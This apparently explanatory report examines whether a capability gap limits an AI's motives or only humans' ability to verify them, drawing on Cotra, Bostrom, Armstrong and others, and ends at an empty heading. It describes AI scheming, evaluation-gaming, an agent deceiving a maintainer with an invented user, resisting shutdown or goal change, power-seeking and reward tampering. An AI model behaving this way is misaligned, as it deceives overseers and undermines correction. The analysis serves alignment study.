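# Does the capability gap between humans and AI limit an AI's motives, or only our ability to check them?

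## What are the two claims, and how do they differ?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of its methods rely on human judgement. People rate a system's answers, write principles for it, or watch how it behaves, and developers then adjust the system. These methods depend on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Many researchers expect AI systems to become far more capable than anyone supervising them, and some conclude that nobody will be able to align such systems.

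Two separate claims can support that conclusion. The *motive claim*, which is about the AI itself, is that good motives cannot exist or last in a mind much more capable than its makers. The *verification claim*, which is about the AI's overseers, is that they cannot confirm that a system more capable than they are has good motives.

The two claims often appear together. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, spoke about both motives and supervision. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports him warning that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things". He also asked how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a far more intelligent system, and likened it to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. The remark about supervision is close to the verification claim. A listener could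 easily hear the remark about wanting as the motive claim, but it falls well short of that, because if intelligence and good motives are different things, a very intelligent system may have good motives or lack them.

An internet forum thread, *The idea of an “aligned superintelligence” seems misguided*, slides from one claim to the other. Its opening argument is that a superintelligence would be so complex that any human model of it must sooner or later fall short, which is a point about what people can know. Further down comes the line "a general intelligence can realign itself", which is a point about what the AI will want. Someone could accept either and reject the other. (One reply in the thread objects that nobody needs a method for aligning every possible superintelligence: "One is enough".)

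### Motives, overseers and the gap between them

A motive, or final goal, is what a system pursues for its own sake, which is separate from how well it can achieve it. An assistant who sincerely wants to help but buys the wrong medicine has a good motive and a gap in his knowledge. What counts as "good" is open to dispute, since people's values conflict and change. This report uses a modest definition, under which a system has good motives if it is really trying to serve the interests of the people it works for. Someone who takes a job in order to rob the employer lacks good motives on any account of values.

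An overseer is the person or group who judges an AI's outputs or motives, using whatever tools they have. A mathematician with proof-checking software is therefore a stronger overseer than the same mathematician with a pencil. Verification means running a check whose result depends on the truth, so that a system with good motives passes and a system with bad ones fails.

The capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI and its overseers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that the usual requirements for keeping an AI under authority, such as its acceptance of correction and shutdown, presuppose "a rough parity of cognitive architecture between governors and governed". The gap varies by domain, and can vary by task within a domain, so it is not the single distance this argument makes it sound like.

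Mathematics is the clearest current case. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, written largely by an unreleased model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician tried to read the paper solving a favourite problem of his, and said that as a journal editor he would have rejected it as unintelligible. Later that month OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a committee of five physicists who are holding the proof back until something convinces them that it is correct. If specialists have this much trouble checking the model's mathematics, its ordinary raters and users cannot judge it unaided.

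And yet the same model failed at most of what it tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of problems posed to it at about 4,000, so that even on OpenAI's own count it got somewhere with fewer than one in ten. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs, and fourteen others needed repairs, so errors were still within somebody's reach. For 42% of the problems there is also a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. That narrows the gap for checking while leaving the gap for discovery as wide as before, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. (Researchers call it the asymmetry of verification when an answer is much easier to check than to produce.)

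People can be far behind a system in one subject, such as mathematics, and still recognise when it is lying, at least when the lie is crude. In the same week as Hinton's warning, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described a safety evaluation in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude put malicious code on a public site. By Field's account, the agent then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. Recognising this as deceit takes no advanced training. The gap that matters for the two claims is the one in judging motives, and a model's score in mathematics is weak evidence about that gap.

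### An eight-year-old hires an adult

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes on AI risk, gave the best-known illustration in a 2021 guest post for Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The child has to choose using only interviews and work trials they design themselves, without résumés or references.

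Three kinds of people apply. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants want to please the child now, or to follow the letter of its instructions, regardless of what happens later. Schemers want the company for their own purposes and will behave well until they have it.

Cotra considers several tests a bright child might use to choose among the applicants. The child could ask each applicant to explain a strategy and pick the most sensible, but an eight-year-old can't tell a sound investment plan from a pleasant-sounding one. The child could also show the applicants how it would make decisions and pick the one whose decisions are most similar. That rewards an adult who runs a huge company the way a child would, or a schemer who is happy to imitate a child for a month. Or the child could give each applicant a trial period in charge and keep the one under whom it was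 happiest, or under whom the bank balance grew most. A sycophant can arrange for either result, and a schemer can wait until the trial is over. A saint could well lose a trial judged on happiness, because a child will probably be less happy with an adult who insists on trips to the dentist than with one who doesn't.

The story is an analogy for deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Developers run a procedure that adjusts the connections in a neural network, over millions of examples, towards whatever scores better. They do not write the system's behaviour by hand, and they usually know little about how the finished network gets its results. The child stands for the human developer, the hiring process for training, and each applicant for a model that training could produce. All three sorts of model would score well while people were watching.

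In the story, some of the adult applicants have good motives, but the child cannot tell which. Cotra stipulates that the pool includes saints, which doesn't show that a saintly superintelligence is possible. Some real adults do put a child's interests before their own, so a gap of that size does not rule out good motives. The gap between people and a future AI could be much larger, as Hinton said of his own comparison to a five-year-old. Human parents also already have affection for their children, whereas an AI's makers would have to instil it. Some researchers think the comparison makes AI too human. Cotra notes that optimists often expect advanced models to work like tools or by habit, without long-term goals. The story does show that having no good applicants is a different problem from being unable to tell good applicants from bad ones.

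Karnofsky makes this clearer in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, where he retells the story as a question about telling the applicants apart and suggests three things that might help the child. Perhaps the child can read minds, which stands for research that decodes what goes on inside a neural network. Perhaps the applicants can criticise one another, so that the child only has to check simple facts. Or perhaps the child can limit what the new hire knows or is allowed to do. The first two would give the child better information and the third would lower the stakes of the choice, but none would add a saint to a pool that lacks one. Karnofsky doesn't promise that they work. If one adult accuses another of deceiving the child and the other denies it, he thinks it "genuinely uncertain" whether an eight-year-old could find out who was right.

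### Neither claim entails the other

The motive claim does not imply the verification claim. If no very capable mind has good motives, then nobody can ever confirm that one does, but only because there is nothing to confirm. The more useful sense of "confirm" is the one given above for verification, a check that gives the right answer whether the motives are good or bad. Such a check could exist even if the motive claim were true. For example, a child who could read minds would have an excellent check on a room of schemers, because it would correctly show that none of them had good motives.

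With that settled, small changes to the story produce all four combinations.

| Motive claim | Verification claim | Case | The child's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Saints apply, and the child reads minds | It hires a saint and knows it |
| False | True | Saints apply, and the child sees only behaviour | It may hire a saint, and can't know whether it has |
| True | False | Every adult able to run the company ends up serving himself, and the child reads minds | It sees this and hires nobody |
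| True | True | The same adults apply, and the child sees only behaviour | It hires someone who seems a saint and finds out too late |

A mother and her baby, which Hinton has used for years as a model for AI, fit the second row because she is devoted to the baby and the baby cannot check her motives. Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub is close to the third row. A grown tiger is stronger than its owner but not smarter, and people know without testing it that it may attack, though knowing this doesn't make the tiger safer to live with.

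The mother example also raises the question of control, which people mix up with the other two claims. Fortune (2025) quotes Hinton calling mother and baby the only model available of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that the parents may share the baby's interests, but the baby is obviously not in control. Both accept that the more capable one means well, but they disagree about whether the weaker one is in charge. Neither the motive claim nor the verification claim settles that disagreement.

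Arguments about control can easily include an unstated assumption about motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts public speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps. The chain under the heading "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable" starts with an AI that surpasses people, adds that such an entity could predict and exploit lesser minds, and ends in manipulation and catastrophe. But a mother could exploit her baby too, so to show that an AI would exploit people, the argument also needs a reason to think its motives are bad, which the gap alone hasn't provided.

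### Four questions inside one

"Can anyone align a mind like that?" therefore needs taking apart. It contains at least four questions:

1. Can good motives exist in a mind far more capable than its makers?
2. Would they last as that mind learned, grew and perhaps rewrote itself?
3. Can training produce them?
4. Can anyone confirm that they are there?

The motive claim amounts to answering "no" to question 1 or question 2. On question 1, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, while some critics call an aligned superintelligence a contradiction in terms. On question 2, Hinton has described a hopeful possibility. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he argued at a science festival in Tenerife that an AI able to edit its own code should be built so that it would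 not want to remove its care for people. A tired mother may wish she could sleep through the crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This comparison describes what lasting good motives would look like but doesn't explain how to create them.

The verification claim is that the answer to question 4 is "no". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states it in a strong form: if the overseer is strictly weaker than the system it audits, some change the system could make to itself would break the rules only in ways the overseer could not detect. This does not establish whether any actual system would make such a change. Hinton gives a less formal version, using "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that rigged its emissions tests, for an AI that detects an evaluation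 and behaves well while it lasts.

Questions 2 and 4 are hard to separate in practice. Karnofsky compares the overseers to King Lear, who had to judge his daughters while he still held the throne. If an AI behaves well under supervision and badly once it has power, its motives may have changed or may have been bad all along, and an outside observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

Question 3 is separate from both claims, because good motives might be possible and durable even if training rarely finds them. Cotra reports that optimists expect training to find a saint fairly easily, while pessimists think saints are "unnatural" and schemers are the easiest to find. The question also connects the two claims, because training rewards what overseers judge to be good. A child who can't tell saints from sycophants when interviewing them will also have trouble telling them apart when rewarding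 them.

Even careful recent work can treat these questions as one. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that "reliably constructing or certifying" an aligned system is generally infeasible across open-ended conditions of use. Constructing is question 3 and certifying is question 4. The paper does separate the two when it describes the field, using terms from an earlier survey. "Forward alignment" produces aligned systems through training, and "backward alignment" evaluates and governs them afterwards. A proof that nobody can certify a system does not show that the system is bad, or that nobody could have built a good one.

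If the motive claim is true, no research on training or checking will make a far more capable AI trustworthy, and the only choices left are not to build one or to keep it too limited to matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Großmann quotes, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. If the motive claim is true, that condition can never be met, and the stop would be permanent.

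If only the verification claim is true, developers might build an AI with good motives or one that schemes against them, and have no way to tell which. This needn't be permanent. Overseers include their tools, so the verification claim can be true with today's tools and false with better ones. The known mathematical limits leave some room for this. Großmann, who is not an optimist, grants that they are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system or every property hard to verify.

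## Can a mind far more capable than its makers have good motives?

The first half of the motive claim is that a mind far more capable than its makers cannot have good motives. This is a claim of impossibility, so one possible example of such a mind with good motives would refute it, even if that mind is unlikely to exist and nobody knows how to build it.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less every point on the graph represents a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, and such skill is useful whatever the end is. Someone who can plan how to move ten thousand tonnes of grain through a war zone could use the same skill to move weapons.

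The qualifier "more or less" allows for a few exceptions, which are unrelated to kindness. A very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The limited human evidence fits the thesis. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) lists famous scientists whose morals ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) through vindictive (Newton) to evil (Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners). But Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, so a pattern among humans is weak evidence about minds very different from ours.

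### What it takes to deny the thesis

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is literally false. An agent whose only wish is to be much less efficient won't be very intelligent for long, so he leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also leaves out goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

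Neither exclusion seems to rule out care for human welfare. This care is complicated, but nurses and parents have it, so it can't be too complex for a more capable mind to hold. It is also about people rather than the AI's intelligence, with one exception. If people most wanted a less capable AI, an AI devoted to their wishes would have a reason to make itself less capable.

Armstrong notes that if someone can measure progress towards a goal, they can turn the measurement into a reward. AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, pursues any reward about as well as any agent could, but no computer can carry out its calculations. Armstrong therefore imagines an AIXI-like being whose task is to design a smaller AI that could run in the real world and would pursue the same goal. Even though this being couldn't exist, such an AI is possible if the being would succeed in designing it.

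A sceptic can simply reply that the being would fail. Armstrong's answer is to spell out how much that reply involves. For any goal G, he argues, a person who says that no highly capable agent could have it must accept seven things. With care for human welfare as G, they come out like this:

1. No efficient system that cares for human welfare can exist in the real world, whatever its design.
2. A designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources, who cared for human welfare, would fail to build an efficient system that shared the concern.
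3. A human society that badly wanted to build such a system would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and deep knowledge of AI.
4. A rich society that set out to promote human welfare could not do it. (Armstrong treats the society itself as the system here.)
5. Alien societies would fail in the same ways.
6. No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient intelligence to care for human welfare.
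7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce a highly efficient intelligence that cared for human welfare.

The claim about a rich society is the easiest to test, and Armstrong thinks it contradicts everything people know about human nature. Public health services know far more medicine than their patients do, and many of them make people healthier. The claim about evolution also looks weak, since evolution produced people, many of whom care about human welfare. But both examples involve minds of human intelligence, so a defender of the motive claim could still argue that minds stop caring about people somewhere above that level. The defender would then need to explain why.

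The list's seven claims amount to one argument. Armstrong says that the later claims all follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. A similar list would make the impossibility of perpetual motion sound absurd: no genius could build such a machine, nor could aliens, nor could a civilisation with a million years to spare. Physicists accept all of these claims because a law of nature supports them. The claim about motives needs a similar law, one that stops very capable minds from caring about people, and so far its defenders have none.

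The step through AIXI works only for goals that someone can measure, and Armstrong sets the difficulties of measuring aside. This is a particular problem for human welfare, which nobody has a way to measure. An agent rewarded for how happy people report being would aim to get people to report being happy, much like the sycophants in Cotra's story.

People care for one another without any such gauge, so a person is a better starting point. Armstrong argues that if human-level AI is possible, engineers could build one with any goal that some human has had, most directly by copying that person's brain in software. They might copy a devoted nurse, for example, and then enhance the copy until it was far more capable than they are. Bostrom thinks such a copy could keep some of her motives, though he warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them. Engineers could instead leave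 the nurse's mind as it is and give her an oracle, Armstrong's term for a superintelligent AI that answers questions accurately. She would ask the oracle what each plan would do to her patients and pick the best one. Together, the nurse and the oracle would be far more capable than any human and would serve her goal.

That example assumes that oracles are possible and that she can make sense of the answers. But anyone who denies that any oracle could exist would have to hold that only minds with certain goals can have a general ability to predict the results of actions. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe, and it is hard to see why it would be true.

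He is less sure about what people could actually build. The claim that the capability gap limits an AI's motives is a case of what he calls incompleteness, the view that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain large classes of goals. He admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness than against the idea that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. He also doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that humans could build.

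### A proof that stops at good behaviour

Forum debaters have tried to go further and prove that an aligned superintelligence is possible, without saying how to build one. An attempt from 2024 runs roughly like this. People following instructions can bring about only a limited number of states of the world, because human brains can hold only instructions of limited length. One of those states is at least as good as all the others, and some set of advice or orders would lead people to it. Human advisers could in principle provide that guidance, and a machine can print anything a person can say. In the crudest case, the machine is a lookup table that pairs every possible input with the right output. A process that achieves the best attainable outcome surely counts as a superintelligence.

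The last step is too quick. Someone who thinks that superintelligence rules out a good future will suspect that the best attainable future has no superintelligence in it. Giving the name to whatever leads there doesn't answer them. (A list with an entry for every possible input would also be far too long to store, though a cleverer program might approximate it.)

A more basic problem is that a lookup table isn't trying to do anything. Its entries would be the same whether the person who filled them in loved humanity or had some unrelated reason for doing it. So the proof establishes good behaviour but not good motives. Armstrong's working definition of a goal would narrow that gap. Under it, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a table that led to human flourishing from every starting point would have one. But the proof is about reaching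 one best state of the world, and looking after people means responding well to whatever happens to them, for as long as they are around.

A simpler argument from the same debate is that a mind better than people at everything must also be better at restraint, so it could, if it chose to, do just what a team of decent, careful people would do in its place. That seems right, and it is a fair answer to the claim that great ability forces a mind to do harm. But it leaves open whether the mind would have the motives to choose this.

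### Is "aligned superintelligence" a contradiction?

Some people think no example could help, because the idea of an aligned superintelligence is a paradox. They say that aligning an AI means making it do only what people approve of, and that people approve of what they can already see to be right. On this view, an AI that never goes beyond that is no smarter than people are, while a smarter one will sometimes do things they wouldn't approve of, and so isn't aligned.

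An example from chess shows where the paradox argument goes wrong. A club player lets an engine choose the moves in a game where the rules permit it. The engine gives up a rook for no reason the player can see, and the player would have vetoed the move if given the chance. Twenty moves later the opponent resigns, so the move served the player's goal. If the player had insisted on approving each move in advance, the play would have been at the player's own level. The argument is right about that arrangement, but sharing a goal with someone doesn't require their advance approval of every action.

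The player does hand over the choice of moves, and some people will find that uncomfortable when more than a game is at stake. But their discomfort is about control, which is separate from motives.

The chess example makes the reply look easier than it is, because chess has an agreed definition of winning and human welfare has no agreed definition. A superintelligence would also have options that nobody has considered and that existing human concepts fit badly. For example, if it could let close friends merge their memories, there may be no settled answer about whether that would be good for them. In such cases, it is unclear what an AI with good motives would do. Still, parents deciding whether to move a child to another country can care about the child even if the question has no clear answer.

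Another version of the paradox is that a superintelligence could get around any constraint people put on it. Perhaps it could, but an AI with good motives would not want to.

### Moral truths that motivate

Philosophers have objected to the orthogonality thesis. If there are moral truths, and nobody can fully grasp them without being moved to act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent mind would grasp them and become good. High intelligence would therefore be incompatible with some goals.

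If David Hume was right, this objection fails. Hume held that a belief, even one about what is good, never moves anyone to act without a desire as well. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. A highly intelligent agent might never form those beliefs. Or engineers might build a powerful system in which nothing works like a belief or a desire, and direct it toward any goal they chose.

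Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense some philosophers use. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. An AI might likewise plan very well but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp moral truth.

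In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) explains that the objection holds only if an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and learning it compels the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström calls them together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of them, but he doesn't rule them out. Armstrong gives a less formal reason for doubt, citing an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

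Whether the objection to orthogonality succeeds makes little difference to the motive claim. If it fails, orthogonality stands, and good motives are among those a very capable mind can have. If it succeeds, a mind far more capable than its makers would understand morality better than they do and would be good because of it, which is nearly the reverse of the motive claim.

The one exception is that the true morality might not favour people. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. The AI would be good by the standard of that morality, but it would not be trying to serve the people it worked for. If every very capable mind had to end up like it,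 the motive claim would be true after all. But to argue for the claim this way, someone would have to establish the whole tall order and also show that a particular morality is true.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) criticise how people use the orthogonality thesis. The standard argument that AI threatens humanity has two premises: AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise. Escaping human control requires general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of pursuing whatever goal one already has. If they are right, the standard argument is invalid.

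Müller and Cannon illustrate their worry with an example, quoted by Häggström, of a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. People who fear AI readily assume that such a machine would realise it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that killing all humans is bad, or that its goal might need reconsidering. If it can think about everything else, it seems arbitrary to assume that it can't think about these things.

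Häggström replies that the machine can have the thought without accepting it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because part of being intelligent is rejecting what is false. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, then killing everyone is not bad so long as the machine wins as many games as before. If "bad" means something else, such as breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine may agree that killing is bad and not care. Making it care would again be very hard. He also doubts that there are two kinds of intelligence, because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

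He points out a weakness in his own reply. Someone had once asked him why a machine whose goal was to make paperclips couldn't see that another goal was worthier and switch to it. He answered that a machine that switched could never really have had paperclips as its final goal. That answer assumes that minds can have fixed final goals, which is part of the theory he was defending.

Müller and Cannon describe a machine that arrives at better goals by reasoning. Häggström describes one that keeps its original goal in most circumstances, and that goal could be a good one. Neither account describes a machine whose intelligence prevents it from caring about people.

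The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is more useful to a defender of the motive claim. It accepts that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but argues that competition among self-improving agents favours goals tied to intelligence itself, such as keeping options open and building a better picture of the world. On this view, if minds are drifting towards any one goal, it is the growth of intelligence rather than human morality or paperclips. Minds that care for people might then be rare, or might lose out to others, but they would still be possible. They would also have reasons to learn and to keep their options open, because those help with almost any goal.

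### Room for bad motives

The arguments that allow for a benevolent superintelligence also allow for a terrible one. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values. A paperclip maximiser could be dangerous without hating anyone, because people are made of matter it could use to make paperclips.

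The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not how likely each one is. Some readers take "orthogonal" to mean statistically unrelated, as if an AI's goal were drawn at random from all possible goals. Disaster would then be close to certain, because very few possible goals leave room for human beings. But developers try to give an AI particular goals with the methods they have, though they may fail.

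Armstrong treats the thesis as a warning that designers can't rely on high intelligence to produce good goals and will have to work to instil them. Bostrom adds in a footnote that this may not be easy, even for someone who already knows how to build the intelligence.

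## Would good motives last as an AI becomes more capable?

The second half of the motive claim is that an AI that started with good motives would lose them as it learned, gained new tools and perhaps rewrote itself. This is more modest than the first half, because on this view a very capable mind could still have good motives.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom gives a general reason to expect motives to last. An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity. Suppose an AI that cares about patients could install an update that would make it care only about the hospital's budget. It has to judge the update by its current motives, and it can foresee that patients would do worse, so it refuses. Hinton's tired mother, who wouldn't give up the instinct that wakes her,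 reasons the same way.

The argument applies to bad final goals as much as good ones, but it covers only final goals, so the AI will still drop a treatment plan that isn't working. For software, Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity (keeping final goals unchanged) matters more than survival, because an AI that expects a copy with the same goals to carry on its work loses little when someone switches it off. He also thinks more capable agents are more likely to recognise such reasons. If so, an AI should become more determined to keep its motives as it becomes more capable.

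Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Someone who stops wanting to run a marathon makes no mistake by skipping the training, because they no longer have the goal it served. Their argument may be right about what counts as irrational, but it is still reasonable to predict that the hospital AI will refuse the update, because it cares today about next year's patients and refusing is an easy way to help them.

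### When an agent would change its own goals

Bostrom allows four exceptions. An agent may change its goals to win trust, for example by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake and letting others verify that it does. It may change them to satisfy or frustrate other people's wishes about what its goals should be. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. And it may delete part of a complicated goal to save storage if it doesn't expect to need that part.

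In each of these cases the change would serve the agent's present goals, so an AI with good motives would make it only if it expected people to benefit. That expectation could be wrong. For example, an AI that deleted its concern for prisoners of war during a long peace would lack that concern when a war came.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the exception about trust. In one example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. The AI would gain from the exchange, but once Alice has been nice, it would gain even more by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean. If she could see the AI rewrite its goals so that it hated breaking its word, she could trust it.

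Their paper opens with a story in which such changes add up. A paperclip maximiser fears that its programmers will turn it off, so it changes its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it divides its concern equally between paperclips, the programmers and humanity, and makes its code easier for people to read. By the time it can turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Much later it meets thousands of equally powerful rivals. Competition forces them to give up more and more of their original goals, until they want almost the same thing and paperclips count for little.

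If the AI had started out caring about people, it would have lost that too, but because of competition with its equals rather than the gap between it and its makers. Miller and colleagues say that an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change. They add that changing a goal wins trust only if others can at least partly observe it. An AI whose motives people couldn't read would gain nothing by improving them to please people.

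An AI that seems to have lost its good motives may never have had them. For example, an AI might have an internal meter that tracks progress towards its goal, and discover that it can raise the reading directly. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI that really had the original goal would judge the tampering by that goal and leave the meter alone. One that tampered would have wanted a high reading all along, and its makers would have been mistaken about its motives.

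### When the world turns out to be different

An agent may find that its goal refers to things that don't exist in the way it thought. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what the world contains. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell which states of the world it wants, because its new model may not mention atoms at all.

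De Blanc proposes translating values from the old model to the new one. A function U gives the value of each state in the old model. A second function, φ, matches each state s in the new model with the old states it most resembles, using probabilities where the match is unclear. The value of s is then the average of U over those old states.

De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program looks for the φ that lets each model best predict what happens in the other. The table shows the best match from ten runs. Its last column applies the same match to a goal that he doesn't consider, standing on the third of the original four squares.

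| New square | Old square it resembles | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted the right-hand end still wants it, but one that wanted the third square now wants the fourth and would count the middle square as half a success. That translation seems sensible, but the original goal doesn't determine whether it is correct. Care for people may have the same problem, because an AI that learned to copy or merge minds would have to decide what counts as a person. The method won't resolve such cases, since de Blanc describes it as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models.

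Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, goes further, concluding that if only minds with changeable values can get through these crises, any AI able to do pioneering science must be open to value drift. That would rule out single-minded paperclip maximisers, but also AIs with a fixed devotion to people.

It is doubtful that an AI would lose the concepts its motives depend on when it adopts a new theory of the world. Physicists accepted quantum mechanics and still loved their children, because they kept the everyday idea of a child alongside the new theory. An AI could do the same. Bostrom mentions that an agent may rewrite its goal to carry it over into a new ontology, and an agent that cared about the goal would have a reason to do this carefully. It could still make a mistake or find several equally good translations.

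### Second thoughts

Reflection can change values even when the facts stay the same. Bostrom observes that some people want to change their goals because those goals are inconsistent. An AI that wanted to be both honest and kind might find that the two conflict, then settle the conflict in a way its makers would hate.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an extreme case from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in which a superintelligence that is also a superb moral philosopher concludes that it should minimise suffering. It reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing, and that people fail to see this because evolution biased them towards staying alive. So it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future conscious beings on the planet, and sets out to act benevolently.

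Metzinger's machine still means well by its own account, but it gives no weight to what people think is good for them. An AI that began with some respect for people's own judgement would have a reason to stop before acting on such a conclusion. Where reflection leads an AI therefore depends on both its starting motives and the quality of its reasoning.

### Good motives and the pull of power

An AI could also become dangerous while keeping its good motives. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The hospital AI can't help patients if someone switches it off, and it could help more of them if it had more money. He argues that even a superintelligence that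 cared only about one small region could use resources from far outside it to plan better and build stronger defences.

The instrumental convergence thesis is meant for cases where nobody knows what an agent wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this explicit by defining a convergent instrumental goal as one that most final goals would make it rational to pursue. If people know that an AI has good motives, they already know a lot about what it wants, and what is true of most goals may not be true of its goals.

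An AI may also have several goals, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what serves one goal may not serve all of them taken together. An AI that wants patients to recover has a reason to stay switched on, but if it also wants the hospital staff to have the final say, it may have a stronger reason to let them switch it off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions how much power an AI would have reason to seek. People also value keeping their options open, but that alone doesn't make them want enough power to permanently disempower everyone else.

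These replies don't help with an AI that cares only about people's health, because it has a reason to resist the staff and no competing reason to give way.

### Parts that multiply

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that an AI's good motives wouldn't save people in the end. Their argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, is about machinery that maintains itself without human help. Hardware wears out, so this machinery would have to run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that supply replacement parts. The parts and the code running on them would vary. Variants whose side effects favoured their own upkeep and copying would become more common, even if the AI never intended it. Hardware and human bodies need very different conditions, so the planet would gradually become unfit for people. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

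A caring AI would try to prevent this, but Ellen and Landry think it couldn't keep up. It would have to detect and correct each harmful side effect, and the equipment for doing so would add parts with side effects of their own. Ellen compares the AI to a rat infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma*. The rat is far more capable than the parasite, but the infection makes the smell of cat urine attractive to it, so it walks towards the cat.

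Critics reply that a caring superintelligence would foresee the danger and design successors that almost never become corrupted. Ellen answers that an AI that can catch errors at one level, such as in stored data, doesn't necessarily know what counts as an error at a higher level, such as in its behaviour.

Perfect control seems out of reach, but people's survival may not require it. A human body can't track everything its cells do, yet it keeps its temperature steady for eighty years. Ellen and Landry need to show that the effects an AI couldn't control would keep growing until they killed people, and showing that control is always incomplete isn't enough. Their argument also applies only to machinery that no longer depends on people, so an AI that took it seriously could leave people in charge of the chip factories. If Ellen and Landry are right, the AI might care about people the whole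 time and still fail to protect them.

### Do values and intelligence grow together?

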